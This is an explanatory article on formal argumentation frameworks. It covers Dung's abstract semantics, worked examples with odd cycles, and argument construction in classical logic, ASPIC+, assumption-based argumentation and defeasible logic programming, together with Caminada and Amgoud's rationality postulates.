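# Argumentation frameworks for reasoning from inconsistent information and choosing among options

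## The problem, the procedure and the basic terms

Formal argumentation is a family of methods in logic and artificial intelligence for reasoning with conflicting information. Its users turn the information into arguments, record which arguments attack which, and calculate which ones to accept. The result can determine what to believe when the available statements contradict each other, and can help determine what to do when each option has reasons for and against it.

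### Two problems

A *knowledge base* is the set of statements or rules from which someone reasons. If it draws on several sources, it may well contain contradictions. One doctor notes, for example, that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and another notes that he is not. Classical logic, the kind that most university courses teach, cannot contain the damage. From a statement p and its negation not-p, anyone can derive any statement q whatever:

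1. p (premise)
2. not-p (premise)
3. p or q (from line 1: if p is true, at least one of the two is true)
4. q (from lines 2 and 3: one of the two is true, and it is not p)

Logicians call this *explosion*. The encyclopedia article *Paraconsistent Logics* dates the argument to the twelfth century. If p is the statement about the allergy, q can be "the patient is 200 years old", and the same four lines can also prove that he is not. Since every statement follows from the knowledge base, deriving one gives no information, and the knowledge base is useless as it stands.

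Switching to intuitionist logic or most other standard non-classical logics does not help, because they are explosive too (Priest, Tanaka and Weber, 2026, *Paraconsistent Logic*). Paraconsistent logics avoid explosion by giving up some classical inference, such as the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. Logic-based argumentation can instead keep classical logic and let each argument use only a consistent part of the knowledge base, so no argument contains both p and not-p. The contradiction then appears as a conflict between two arguments, and the remaining task is to decide which of them to accept.

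The second problem is choice. The doctor has to decide whether to prescribe penicillin, which would clear the infection but might cause a dangerous reaction. These reasons for and against the drug do not contradict each other, and both may be sound. The doctor needs a ranking of the options, since "prescribe penicillin" is not true or false in the way that "the patient is allergic" is. The two problems are still connected, because the reason against the drug depends on a disputed belief about the allergy. A *belief argument* (an "epistemic argument" in the literature) supports a statement about the world, and an *option argument* (a "practical argument" in the literature) counts for or against choosing an option.

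### Where the methods came from

Argumentation frameworks come partly from philosophy. The legal philosopher Hart observed in 1949 that the conditions for a legal concept are sufficient only in ordinary cases. For example, an offer and an acceptance normally make a binding contract, but not if one party was insane. Such a reason is *defeasible*, meaning that it supports a conclusion but further information can defeat it even though its premises remain true. In *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, Prakken credits the American philosopher John Pollock with what was arguably the first mature formal system for reasoning with such arguments, published in 1987. Pollock had the idea in 1979 but did not publish it at first because, as he later wrote, he was "ignorant of AI" and did not think anyone would be interested.

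AI researchers were by then working on a similar problem under another name. Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that an extra premise never removes a conclusion, but everyday reasoning is not. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that Tweety can fly, but retract this when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. *Nonmonotonic logics*, which became fashionable around 1980, formalise this kind of retraction. Later in the decade, some of their developers began to treat it as a competition between arguments. Logic programming, in which a program consists of logical rules, suggested the same idea. Such programs use "negation as failure", in which not-P holds if the attempt to derive P fails. A successful derivation of P therefore counts against every derivation that relied on not-P.

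Phan Minh Dung, a computer scientist in Bangkok, unified these lines of work in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). The paper assumes only a set of arguments and a relation of attack between them. Dung showed that his theory includes, as special cases, Pollock's system, several nonmonotonic logics, several interpretations of logic programs, and the "stable solutions" that von Neumann and Morgenstern had defined for games with many players. Dung was not the first to study how to evaluate arguments, as Prakken notes, but his definitions became the de facto standard. Papers as recent as *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (2026) still begin with them.

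Argumentation has been used specifically to handle inconsistency since about 1993, when groups in London and Toulouse began to build arguments by ordinary deduction from inconsistent databases. In this approach an argument can go wrong only in its premises, whereas Pollock's approach also allows weak steps between premises and conclusion.

Early argument-based models of decision making had little to do with the work on inconsistent beliefs. Benjamin Franklin recommended listing pros and cons in a letter of 1772, but Toni (2017), in *Explaining rational decision making by arguing*, dates argument-based decision making in AI to the early 1990s. Amgoud and Prade (2004), in *Using Arguments for Making Decisions*, still worked out their method for consistent knowledge and consistent goals, and left partly inconsistent ones as a possible extension. Amgoud (2005), in *A Unified Setting for Inference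 and Decision*, wrote that AI researchers had always treated inference and decision separately. She proposed a joint model of belief and choice, which she described as the first in argumentation.

### Dung's framework

An *argumentation framework* consists of a set A of arguments and a list R of ordered pairs drawn from A. If the pair (x, y) belongs to R, then x *attacks* y, which means that accepting x counts against y. The framework is a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. The internal structure of the arguments does not matter at this stage. A *semantics* is a rule that determines, from the graph alone, which sets of arguments someone could reasonably accept together. Each such set is an *extension*.

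Dung's definitions rest on two tests. A set S is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S, which also excludes any argument that attacks itself. And S *defends* an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. An argument with no attackers passes this second test trivially, so even the empty set defends it. Write F(S) for the set of all arguments that S defends. Then:

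- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all of its own members, so that S ⊆ F(S).
- S is a *complete extension* if it is admissible and contains everything it defends, so that S = F(S).
- The *grounded extension* is the smallest complete extension.
- A *preferred extension* is a largest admissible set, meaning one that is not part of any bigger admissible set.
- A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

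Every stable extension is preferred, every preferred extension is complete, and the grounded extension is part of every complete one. Each framework has exactly one grounded extension and at least one preferred extension, though either may be empty. A framework may have no stable extension. For instance, if its only argument attacks itself, the only preferred extension is the empty set, which is not stable because it does not attack the argument outside it.

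If an admissible set S defends an argument x, then adding x to S gives another admissible set, a result Dung calls the Fundamental Lemma. S already defends x and its own members, so the larger set could fail to be admissible only if x and S were in conflict. If x attacked a member of S, some member of S would attack x, because S defends its members. S would therefore contain an attacker of x whether the conflict began with x or with S. But S also defends x, so some member of S would attack that attacker, which is impossible because members of an admissible set don't attack each other. A reasoner can therefore add defended arguments one at a time without ever having to remove one.

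The lemma also gives a way to calculate the grounded extension. The calculation starts with F(∅), which contains exactly the arguments without attackers, and applies F to each result until a round adds nothing new. Adding arguments to a set never reduces what it defends, so the sets only grow, and in a finite graph the process must end. In practice, one accepts the arguments that have no attackers, rejects everything they attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and continues in this way. Arguments that the process never reaches remain undecided.

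Dung illustrates this with a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the other side for blocking negotiations, because its government does not recognise his own (argument i₁). The second replies that the first government does not recognise his either (argument a). These two arguments attack each other. The first speaker then adds that the other government is terrorist (argument i₂), which would justify the refusal to recognise it and so attacks a. Only i₂ has no attacker, so F(∅) = {i₂}. Since i₂ attacks a, the only attacker of i₁, the next round gives {i₁, i₂}. A further round adds nothing. Dung took his principle from the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The procedure accepts the charge of terrorism because no argument attacks it, whether or not the charge is true.

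Without i₂, both remaining arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the calculation adds no arguments. The standard example of this pattern is the Nixon diamond. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. The grounded extension is empty, but there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and both are stable.

A framework may have several extensions. An argument is *skeptically accepted* if it belongs to every extension and *credulously accepted* if it belongs to at least one. Under preferred semantics, both arguments about Nixon are credulously accepted and neither is skeptically accepted. These two arguments attack each other, so credulously accepted arguments cannot always be safely combined. If there were no extensions, every argument would trivially belong to all of them, so Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin,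 in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, restrict both definitions to cases with at least one extension.

Skeptical acceptance under preferred semantics is less cautious than the grounded extension. Suppose that x and y attack each other, both attack z, and z attacks w. The preferred extensions are {x, w} and {y, w}. Both contain w because x and y each defend it against z, so w is skeptically accepted. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker and the calculation does not consider the cases of accepting x and accepting y separately.

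### A worked example

A graph from Amgoud and Besnard (2013), in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*, brings out the differences between the semantics. It has seven arguments, a to g, and eight attacks:

a→d, a→f, b→e, c→b, d→a, d→c, e→c, f→g

Each of the seven arguments has at least one attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the grounded extension is empty.

The analysis of the other semantics starts with the mutual attack between a and d, because every non-empty admissible set contains one of them. A set containing f must also contain d, the only attacker of f's attacker a. A set containing g must contain a, which attacks g's attacker f. Argument b is attacked by c, which only d and e attack. Since b attacks e, a set containing b must contain d. Neither c nor e can belong to any admissible set, because defending c against e requires b, which c attacks, and defending e against b requires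 c, which e attacks.

Suppose first that the set contains d. Then d defends itself and f by attacking a, and defends b by attacking c. So F({d}) = {b, d, f}. Applying F again changes nothing, which means this set is complete. It is also a stable extension because it attacks every argument outside it: d attacks a and c, b attacks e, and f attacks g.

Now suppose the set contains a. Then a defends itself against d, and it defends g by attacking f. So F({a}) = {a, g}, and applying F again changes nothing. This set is complete too, and no admissible set is larger, so it is preferred. It is not stable, because it attacks d and f but not b, c or e.

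| Semantics | Extensions | Skeptically accepted | Credulously accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Complete | ∅, {a, g}, {b, d, f} | none | a, b, d, f, g |
| Preferred | {a, g}, {b, d, f} | none | a, b, d, f, g |
| Stable | {b, d, f} | b, d, f | b, d, f |

The choice of semantics matters here because someone who reasons skeptically accepts b, d and f with stable extensions but nothing with preferred extensions.

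### The part played by the odd cycle

The difference between the two comes from the cycle b→e→c→b. The arguments b, e and c are like three witnesses, each of whom testifies that the next is unreliable. If b is accepted, e is rejected. If nothing else attacks c, then c must be accepted, because its only attacker has been rejected. But c attacks b, so b must be rejected after all. Starting from e or c leads to the same contradiction. Accepted and rejected arguments must alternate around a cycle, which is impossible with an odd number of arguments. In a cycle of two or four arguments, they can alternate in two ways.

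In the worked example, d is the only argument outside the cycle that attacks a member of it. Accepting d removes c and breaks the cycle, so b is accepted and e is rejected. Accepting a removes d, which leaves the three witnesses b, c and e discrediting each other. Preferred semantics allows this and leaves all three undecided. Stable semantics allows no undecided arguments, so it rejects {a, g}. This is a questionable reason for rejecting a, since its only attacker is d, which it attacks in return, as in the Nixon diamond. Stable semantics favours d because accepting d happens to resolve a dispute elsewhere in the graph, and g is rejected along with a.

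An odd cycle does not always have this effect. If we delete the attack from a to d, then d has no attacker, and the grounded calculation gives first {d} and then {b, d, f}. That set is now the only complete extension, so all the semantics agree even though the cycle is still there. Every finite framework without an odd cycle has a stable extension, as implied by a theorem of Richardson that Zhang and Liu (2026) cite in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*.

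Dung had already proved a related result about controversial arguments. An argument x is *controversial* with respect to y if one chain of attacks from x to y has an even length, so that x indirectly defends y, and another has an odd length, so that x indirectly attacks y. The preferred and stable extensions coincide if there is no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. In a cycle of three, every argument is controversial with respect to every other, because going round the cycle once more adds three attacks and turns an even chain into an odd one. Zhang and Liu generalise Dung's condition by considering other sets of paths.

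Researchers disagree about what should happen when odd cycles cause problems. Some logic programmers held that a knowledge base without a stable interpretation must contain a mistake. Dung used examples from game theory and the matching of marriage partners to show that such systems can be meaningful. Pollock objected to the unequal treatment of odd and even cycles. Two witnesses who discredit each other yield two preferred extensions, while three who do so in a circle yield a single empty one, and it is not obvious why the number of witnesses should matter.

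The CF2 semantics, which Baroni and colleagues describe, removes the inequality. It divides the graph into groups of arguments that can all reach each other along attacks, and works through the groups in the order in which they attack one another. In each group it selects a largest conflict-free set from the arguments that earlier choices have not ruled out. On the graph above, choosing d leads to {b, d, f} as before. Choosing a leads to three extensions, {a, b, g}, {a, c, g} and {a, e, g}, one for each witness. However, CF2 extensions need not be admissible. In {a, b, g}, for example, nothing defends b against the attack from c. Whether this is acceptable probably depends on the application, but it is not acceptable where an accepted argument must be able to survive every known objection.

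### The procedure

All of these calculations require a graph that has already been built. Baroni and colleagues warn against treating the abstract theory as self-sufficient, since it covers only the evaluation of arguments under attack. To draw conclusions from a knowledge base, they add a step before evaluation to construct the arguments and attacks, and a step after it to derive accepted conclusions from the accepted arguments. Amgoud makes the strength of arguments a separate step, and observes that reasoning about beliefs and reasoning about decisions differ mainly at the end, when reasoning about beliefs produces conclusions and reasoning about decisions produces an ordering of options. A question of belief needs only the first four steps below, while a choice among options needs all seven.

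1. Build arguments from the knowledge base.
2. Find the attacks between them.
3. Weigh the arguments, by ranking them or by giving them numbers.
4. Evaluate the graph to see which arguments stand, or how strong each one is.
5. Derive the reasons for and against each option.
6. Filter out the reasons that rest on refuted beliefs.
7. Rank the options by comparing the reasons that remain.

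## Building arguments and attacks from conflicting information

Before anyone can evaluate a graph, they must decide what counts as an argument and when one argument attacks another. One approach builds arguments by deduction in classical logic, while ASPIC+, assumption-based argumentation and defeasible logic programming build them from rules. These approaches can produce different attacks from the same information, and therefore different conclusions.

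### Arguments in classical logic

Let Σ be a knowledge base of logical formulas. An *argument* is a pair (H, h), where H is a set of premises and h is a conclusion. Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, give the usual four conditions:

1. H is a subset of Σ.
2. H is consistent.
3. H entails h.
4. No proper subset of H entails h.

Condition 2 prevents explosion, and condition 4, minimality, keeps out irrelevant premises. Suppose Σ contains "the patient has a fever" and "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Without minimality, the two premises together would form an argument that the patient has a fever, and any objection to the allergy premise would count as an attack on that argument.

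Attacks come from logical conflict, and there are two basic kinds:

- (H, h) *undercuts* (H′, h′) if h is equivalent to the negation of one of the premises in H′.
- (H, h) *rebuts* (H′, h′) if h is equivalent to the negation of h′.

Two arguments that rebut each other always do so mutually, whereas an undercut may go in one direction only.

Conditions 2 and 4 are hard to check. *Complexity Classifications for logic-based Argumentation* (2013) shows that deciding whether a base contains any argument for a given claim is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be harder than testing consistency. *Equipping sequent-based argumentation with defeasible assumptions* (Borg, 2018) uses a construction that drops both conditions and requires only that the premises entail the conclusion. The attacks then have to handle explosion, since contradictory premises entail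 every conclusion. *Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the base {p, q, ¬p∨¬q, r}. The first three formulas contradict each other, so they entail ¬r, although r has nothing to do with the conflict. But it is a truth of logic that the three formulas are not all true, so an argument with no premises can establish this. That argument attacks every argument that uses all three formulas. No argument can attack it because it has no premises to deny, so r remains accepted.

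### The six-argument example

Amgoud and Vesic illustrate the classical construction with the base {x, ¬y, x→y}. To make it concrete, let x mean that the patient had a rash after taking penicillin, and y that the patient is allergic to it. The three formulas could come from a nurse who saw the rash, a doctor who noted that there was no allergy, and a textbook that links the two. Any two of them are consistent, but all three are not. The main arguments are:

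| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | x | x | none |
| a₂ | ¬y | ¬y | none |
| a₃ | x→y | x→y | none |
| a₄ | x, ¬y | x∧¬y | a₃, a₅, a₆ |
| a₅ | ¬y, x→y | ¬x | a₁, a₄, a₆ |
| a₆ | x, x→y | y | a₂, a₄, a₅ |

The last column follows from the definition. The conclusion of a₄ is equivalent to the negation of x→y, so a₄ undercuts every argument that has x→y as a premise. Similarly, a₅ undercuts every argument that uses x, and a₆ every argument that uses ¬y. The conclusions of a₁, a₂ and a₃ do not negate any single formula in the base, so these arguments undercut nothing.

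Each of the six arguments has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. For the stable extensions, note that a₄, a₅ and a₆ all attack each other, so an extension contains at most one of them. It must also contain at least one, because only these three arguments attack anything. Choosing a₄ rules out a₃, a₅ and a₆, which leaves a₁ and a₂ without any accepted attacker. The other two choices work the same way, so the stable extensions are:

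- {a₁, a₂, a₄}: the rash occurred, there is no allergy, and the textbook rule is wrong.
- {a₂, a₃, a₅}: there is no allergy, the rule is right, and the rash did not occur.
- {a₁, a₃, a₆}: the rash occurred, the rule is right, and the patient is allergic.

Each extension gives up one formula and keeps the other two, which form a maximal consistent subset of the base.

The set {a₁, a₂, a₃} is conflict-free, even though its conclusions contradict each other, but it is not admissible because it cannot defend its members against the attacks from a₄, a₅ and a₆. This result depends on including arguments that combine premises.

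Whether an extension's conclusions are consistent also depends on the kind of attack. If we use rebuttal alone, the six arguments form three separate pairs: a₁ and a₅, a₂ and a₆, a₃ and a₄. A stable extension takes one argument from each pair, which gives eight extensions. Four of them, including {a₁, a₂, a₃}, have contradictory conclusions. Amgoud and Besnard show that symmetric attacks are unsuitable in general for bases in which three or more formulas conflict only when taken together.

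Broadening the definition of undercut can also cause inconsistency. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* (2018) points out that in classical logic an argument can deny several premises jointly without denying any one of them. Arieli and colleagues call this an undercut, and use "direct undercut" for the narrower definition above. In the example, each formula supports an argument that the other two are not both true. Under the broader definition, the arguments with at most one premise therefore attack all the others but not each other, so they form a stable extension that contains the inconsistent formulas x, ¬y and x→y. The narrower definition avoids this.

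### Infinitely many arguments

The six arguments are only a selection. From x alone, classical logic derives x∧x, x∨y, x∨z and so on, and each conclusion gives another argument. Amgoud, Besnard and Vesic (2014) prove in *Equivalence in logic-based argumentation* that any finite propositional base with at least one consistent formula yields infinitely many arguments.

They also show how to reduce these to a finite number. The first step discards arguments whose conclusions mention atoms absent from the base, such as z above. The second keeps one argument from each group with equivalent premises and equivalent conclusions, which leaves a *core*. Under the narrower definition of undercut, equivalent arguments have the same attackers and attack the same arguments, so they belong to the same extensions and one representative is enough. With stable semantics, the skeptical conclusions lost in the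 first step can be recovered, because they follow logically from those of the core.

For a base with n formulas and m atoms, the core has at most 2ⁿ · 2^(2^m) arguments, since there are 2ⁿ possible sets of premises and 2^(2^m) non-equivalent formulas. For the base {x, ¬y, x→y}, this bound is 8 · 16 = 128, but the core has only 16 arguments because most combinations fail one of the four conditions. The ten arguments missing from the table do not undercut anything, so they do not affect which of the original six belong to each stable extension. One of the ten has no premises and concludes a tautology. Nothing attacks it, and it is the only member of the core's grounded extension. A core can be large, since five atoms already give more than four billion non-equivalent formulas.

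Leaving out too many arguments can change the result. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, an expert argues that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a child says that Stradivari did not make it. If the graph contains only these two arguments, the child's undercuts the expert's, and only the child's is accepted. But the expert's premises also yield the simpler argument that Stradivari made the violin, which attacks the child's argument in return. With this third argument included, both original arguments are credulously accepted.

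### ASPIC+

Many everyday generalisations have exceptions, and classical logic has no special way to write them. ASPIC+ does. Modgil and Prakken (2013), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, describe it as a framework for specifying argumentation systems, since it leaves the choice of language and rules to the user. Its building blocks are:

- *axioms*, which are premises that nobody may attack, and *ordinary premises*, which are open to attack
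- *strict rules* (written →), whose conclusions must hold if their conditions do
- *defeasible rules* (written ⇒), whose conclusions hold unless there is a good reason against them
- a name for each defeasible rule, so that other rules can refer to it
- a list of which statements conflict with which.

An argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies rules until it reaches a conclusion. Suppose that a doctor argues from the ordinary premise "rash" and the defeasible rule d₁: rash ⇒ allergic. There are three ways to attack this argument:

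- *Undermining* attacks an ordinary premise. A second nurse reports that there was no rash.
- *Rebutting* attacks the conclusion of a defeasible rule. A skin test was negative, and a negative test ⇒ not allergic.
- *Undercutting* attacks the step between them. The patient had glandular fever at the time, and glandular fever ⇒ d₁ does not apply, because the illness can explain the rash.

The undercutting argument attacks only the inference from the rash to the allergy. If the glandular fever is not in dispute, nothing attacks this argument, so it belongs to the grounded extension and the doctor's argument is rejected. No accepted argument then attacks the one based on the negative test, so we conclude that the patient is not allergic. Whether there was a rash remains undecided because the two nurses' reports undermine each other.

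The word "undercut" therefore has two meanings in this literature. As Arieli and colleagues note, a classical undercut is closer to undermining in ASPIC+.

Two restrictions limit the attacks between arguments. First, an argument attacks only through its final conclusion. An argument that Tweety does not fly attacks the argument that Tweety flies, but a longer argument that goes on to infer that Tweety has no wings does not. Without this restriction, every continuation of an attacking argument would also be an attacker, and with full classical logic there would be infinitely many. Second, no argument can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule. The rule's premises guarantee its conclusion, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must disagree with a premise or with an earlier defeasible step.

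The second restriction makes more work for whoever writes the rules. For example, an argument that penicillin is safe cannot rebut the conclusion of the strict rule "allergic → penicillin is unsafe". It can attack the doctor's argument only by using the reversed rule "penicillin is safe → not allergic" to rebut the defeasible step from rash to allergy. Modgil and Prakken's consistency results hold if the user supplies all such reversed versions of the strict rules, a condition called closure under transposition.

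### Assumption-based argumentation

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) has only one kind of attack. *An abstract, argumentation-theoretic approach to default reasoning* (Bondarenko, Dung and colleagues, 1997) defines an ABA framework as a set of strict rules, a set of *assumptions*, and a *contrary* for each assumption. A set of assumptions attacks an assumption if the rules derive that assumption's contrary from the set. Anything open to dispute must therefore be an assumption.

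Their main example is the principle that a person is innocent unless proved guilty. In classical logic, one might write this as "not guilty → innocent". But this formula gives no conclusion when there is no evidence either way, so the defence would have to prove that the accused is not guilty. In ABA, "not guilty" is an assumption with the contrary "guilty", and a rule leads from the assumption to "innocent". With no evidence of guilt, nothing attacks the assumption, so the accused is innocent.

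We can extend the example with a rule that the accused is guilty if he confessed and the confession was voluntary. "Voluntary" is another assumption, with the contrary "coerced". If the accused confessed, the assumption "voluntary" leads to "guilty", which attacks "not guilty". If the court then establishes coercion as a fact, "coerced" follows without any assumptions. The attack on "not guilty" fails, and "not guilty" is accepted again.

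ABA can also express defaults that defeat themselves. Bondarenko and colleagues mention the rule that a person is innocent if not proved innocent. The assumption "not innocent" then leads to its own contrary, so it attacks itself. A framework with only this rule has no stable extension, for the same reason as with the self-attacking argument in the previous section.

Since extensions in ABA are sets of assumptions, one can calculate them without listing every argument. Where a list is useful, *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) proves that it needs at most 2ᵃ · s arguments once redundant ones are removed, where a is the number of assumptions and s the number of sentences in the language. The confession example has two assumptions and six sentences, so the limit is 24 arguments. However, to represent a defeasible rule, the user has to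 add an assumption to its conditions, such as "the rule applies in this case", and say what would count against that assumption.

### Defeasible logic programming

Defeasible logic programming (DeLP) starts from a question instead of a complete graph. In García and Simari's version, presented in *Defeasible Logic Programming*, a program consists of facts, strict rules and defeasible rules. The facts and strict rules must together be consistent. An argument for a conclusion is a minimal set of defeasible rules that, combined with the facts and strict rules, yields the conclusion without producing a contradiction.

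Their example concerns a hen called Tina. Tina is a chicken and she is scared, and a strict rule makes every chicken a bird. Three of the defeasible rules concern flying: birds fly, chickens do not fly, and scared chickens fly. To answer the question "does Tina fly?", the system builds a *dialectical tree*:

1. The root is an argument for the answer, such as "Tina flies because she is a bird".
2. Below it are its defeaters, which are the counterarguments that are not weaker. Here there is one: "Tina does not fly because she is a chicken". It is stronger because it relies on more specific information.
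3. Below that is its own defeater, "Tina flies because she is a scared chicken", which is more specific still.
4. No defeater of this last argument remains, so it stands. An argument further up the tree stands only if all the defeaters directly below it have fallen. The argument about chickens therefore falls, the root stands, and the answer is yes.

To keep a dispute from going in circles, García and Simari bar an argument from reappearing lower in the same branch and require each side's arguments to be consistent with one another. They also prevent a side from winning just because it has more arguments of equal strength. Suppose that Hobbes is a tiger, which suggests that he is dangerous, but also a baby and a pet, each of which suggests that he is not. If none of these reasons is stronger than another, the argument from "pet" cannot defend the argument from "baby" against the argument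 from "tiger", and whether Hobbes is dangerous is "undecided".

DeLP also finds conflicts that arise only through strict rules. If a strictly implies h and c strictly implies not-h, then arguments for a and for c are counterarguments to each other, even though a and c are not direct opposites. The user need not write the reversed rules that ASPIC+ requires.

### Choosing a construction

Classical logic suits a base of factual statements from several sources, any of which may be mistaken. It allows inference in every valid direction, including from "no allergy" back to "no rash" in argument a₅. This is a disadvantage for rules with exceptions. For example, a base may state that Tweety is a penguin, that penguins are birds, that birds fly, and that penguins do not fly. In classical logic, the last three statements entail that Tweety is not a penguin, so they form an argument against the only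 observed fact. ASPIC+ avoids this argument if the user makes the observation an axiom and the statements about flying defeasible. Modgil and Prakken hold that a model of human reasoning needs defeasible rules for this reason. *Non-monotonic Reasoning in Deductive Argumentation* favours classical logic as a better reflection of the deductive reasoning in discussions and debates.

ASPIC+ is the most convenient of the four when people need to state exceptions and to dispute premises, conclusions and inferences separately. Its graph can be large, and it contains infinitely many arguments if the strict rules include all valid classical inferences. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) notes that the original definition of an argument also allowed trees that go back through rule after rule without ever reaching a premise. Later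 versions exclude these trees. ABA is simpler when the disputes concern presumptions and what would overturn them. DeLP is a natural choice for answering individual questions from a large set of rules, because it constructs only the arguments that bear on the question.

Recent work has mostly extended ASPIC+ rather than replaced it. *Some Results about the Expressivity of Preference-Incomplete Structured Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) takes it as the baseline, and *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) applies it to moral decisions. Two developments make a practical difference to the choice:

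- Users may no longer have to accept the ban on rebutting strict conclusions. *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support* (2026) describes a variant by Heyninck and Straßer that allows such rebuttals and still gives consistent conclusions under grounded semantics. The paper's own variant, Deductive ASPIC⊕, also records how the conditions of a strict rule support its conclusion.
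- Rules with variables, such as "if X is a bird, then X flies", are easier to write than a separate rule for each bird, but a system must usually replace them with individual instances before it builds arguments. *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) uses the database query language Datalog for this step.

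## Checking that the conclusions are consistent and useful

A semantics depends only on the attacks in the graph, so it can accept arguments whose conclusions contradict each other. The people who design a system therefore need to test its accepted conclusions as well as its graph. Caminada and Amgoud, in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms* (2007), proposed three such tests for systems with strict and defeasible rules. These *rationality postulates* apply to every extension:

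- *Closure*: if the conclusions of an extension meet the conditions of a strict rule, they also include what the rule concludes.
- *Direct consistency*: no two conclusions of an extension contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency*: no contradiction appears even after we apply the strict rules to these conclusions as often as possible.

Closure and direct consistency together guarantee indirect consistency, because applying the strict rules to a closed set of conclusions adds nothing new. Amgoud and Besnard report that most rule-based systems violated these postulates, which may look too obvious to need stating.

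### The married bachelor

Caminada and Amgoud's best-known example is about a man called John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and often goes out late with his friends. One defeasible rule leads from the ring to "John is married", and another leads from the late nights to "John is a bachelor". Two strict rules add that a married man has a wife and that a bachelor does not. This gives four arguments besides the two facts:

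- M: John is married, because of the ring.
- W: John has a wife, because of M.
- B: John is a bachelor, because of the late nights.
- N: John has no wife, because of B.

Suppose that an argument may rebut any conclusion. W and N then attack each other, but nothing attacks M or B, because no rule makes "married" and "bachelor" conflict directly. The grounded extension contains both M and B, so the system concludes that John is a married bachelor and leaves open whether he has a wife. Direct consistency holds, but closure and indirect consistency fail.

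ASPIC+ forbids rebutting the conclusion of a strict rule. Adding only this ban makes the result worse, because W and N no longer attack each other. With no attacks left, the system accepts both that John has a wife and that he does not.

The usual repair combines the ban with the reversed strict rules described in the previous section. Here the reversed rules are "no wife → not married" and "has a wife → not a bachelor". N now extends to an argument N′ that John is not married, and W extends to an argument W′ that he is not a bachelor. N′ attacks the defeasible step in M, and therefore also attacks W and W′, which contain that step. In the same way, W′ attacks B, N and N′. There are two preferred extensions, one containing the two facts and {M, W, W′}, the other containing the two facts and {B, N, N′}. Both satisfy all three postulates. The grounded extension contains only the facts.

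Under preferred semantics, the reversed rules still need the ban. Without it, M could attack N′ in return, and B could attack W′. M and B would then defend themselves and could belong to the same preferred extension, which would again make John a married bachelor. Under grounded semantics, the reversed rules solve this example without the ban, because mutual attacks leave all the disputed arguments undecided.

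### Why symmetric attacks fail in logic

The same problem arises when the arguments come from classical logic. Amgoud and Besnard restate the postulates for any logic in which extra premises never remove a conclusion. Closure now means an extension's conclusions include everything that follows from them. Since strict rules are no longer treated separately, one consistency postulate is enough.

A system could meet these demands by accepting almost nothing, so Amgoud and Besnard use three further postulates. The first requires an extension that contains an argument to contain every argument built from some or all of the same premises. The second requires an extension to contain every argument whose premises and conclusion it accepts. The third protects undisputed information by requiring every extension to contain all the arguments that use only *free* premises. A premise is free if it belongs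 to no *minimal conflict*, which is an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if we remove any one formula.

Consider the base {x, y, x→¬y}. It is the allergy base from the previous section if x means that the patient had a rash after taking penicillin and y now means that the patient has no allergy. The three formulas form a minimal conflict. Assume that the attack relation is *conflict-dependent*, which means that one argument attacks another only if their combined premises are inconsistent. Assume also that it is symmetric, so that every attacked argument attacks back. Then:

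1. Each formula in the base supports a one-premise argument for itself.
2. Any two of the formulas are consistent, so none of these three arguments attacks another.
3. If some other argument attacks one of the three, that one attacks it in return.
4. The three arguments are therefore conflict-free and defend themselves, although their conclusions are jointly inconsistent.

These steps do not depend on the details of the attack relation. Amgoud and Besnard prove that every symmetric, conflict-dependent relation violates consistency if the base has a minimal conflict of three or more formulas. This happens because an attack connects only two arguments, while such a conflict needs at least three.

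One-way attacks avoid the problem. With the narrower undercut, the three one-premise arguments in the six-argument example attack nothing, so they cannot defend themselves.

Adding rebuttal to these undercuts in the hope of catching more conflicts is unsafe. Vesic (2013), in *Identifying the Class of Maxi-Consistent Operators in Argumentation*, found that this combination fails. The one-premise arguments can then rebut their attackers, so the inconsistent set can defend itself again.

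### What the extensions amount to

In 1970, Rescher and Manor proposed a way to reason from an inconsistent base without constructing arguments. Their method accepts whatever follows from every maximal consistent subset of the base. Claudette Cayrol proved in 1995 that, with the narrower undercut, stable extensions correspond one-to-one to these subsets. Each extension consists of all the arguments that can be built from its subset.

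To see why, take a maximal consistent subset S and all the arguments with premises in S. These arguments do not attack each other, because S is consistent. Any other argument uses some premise φ from outside S. Since S is maximal, adding φ would make it inconsistent, so S entails not-φ. Some argument from S therefore concludes not-φ and attacks the outside argument. This makes the set of arguments from S a stable extension.

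If the arguments in a stable extension used premises φ₁, …, φₙ that form a minimal conflict, the first n−1 would yield an argument for not-φₙ, which attacks a member of the extension. The extension would have to attack this argument, and could do so only by denying one of its premises. But some member of the extension also uses that premise, so the extension would attack one of its own members. Its premises must therefore be consistent. They must also be maximal, because otherwise the extension would be a proper part of another stable extension, which is impossible.

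The grounded extension also corresponds to the set of all arguments built from free premises. The conclusions of these arguments are known in the older literature as the *free consequences* of the base.

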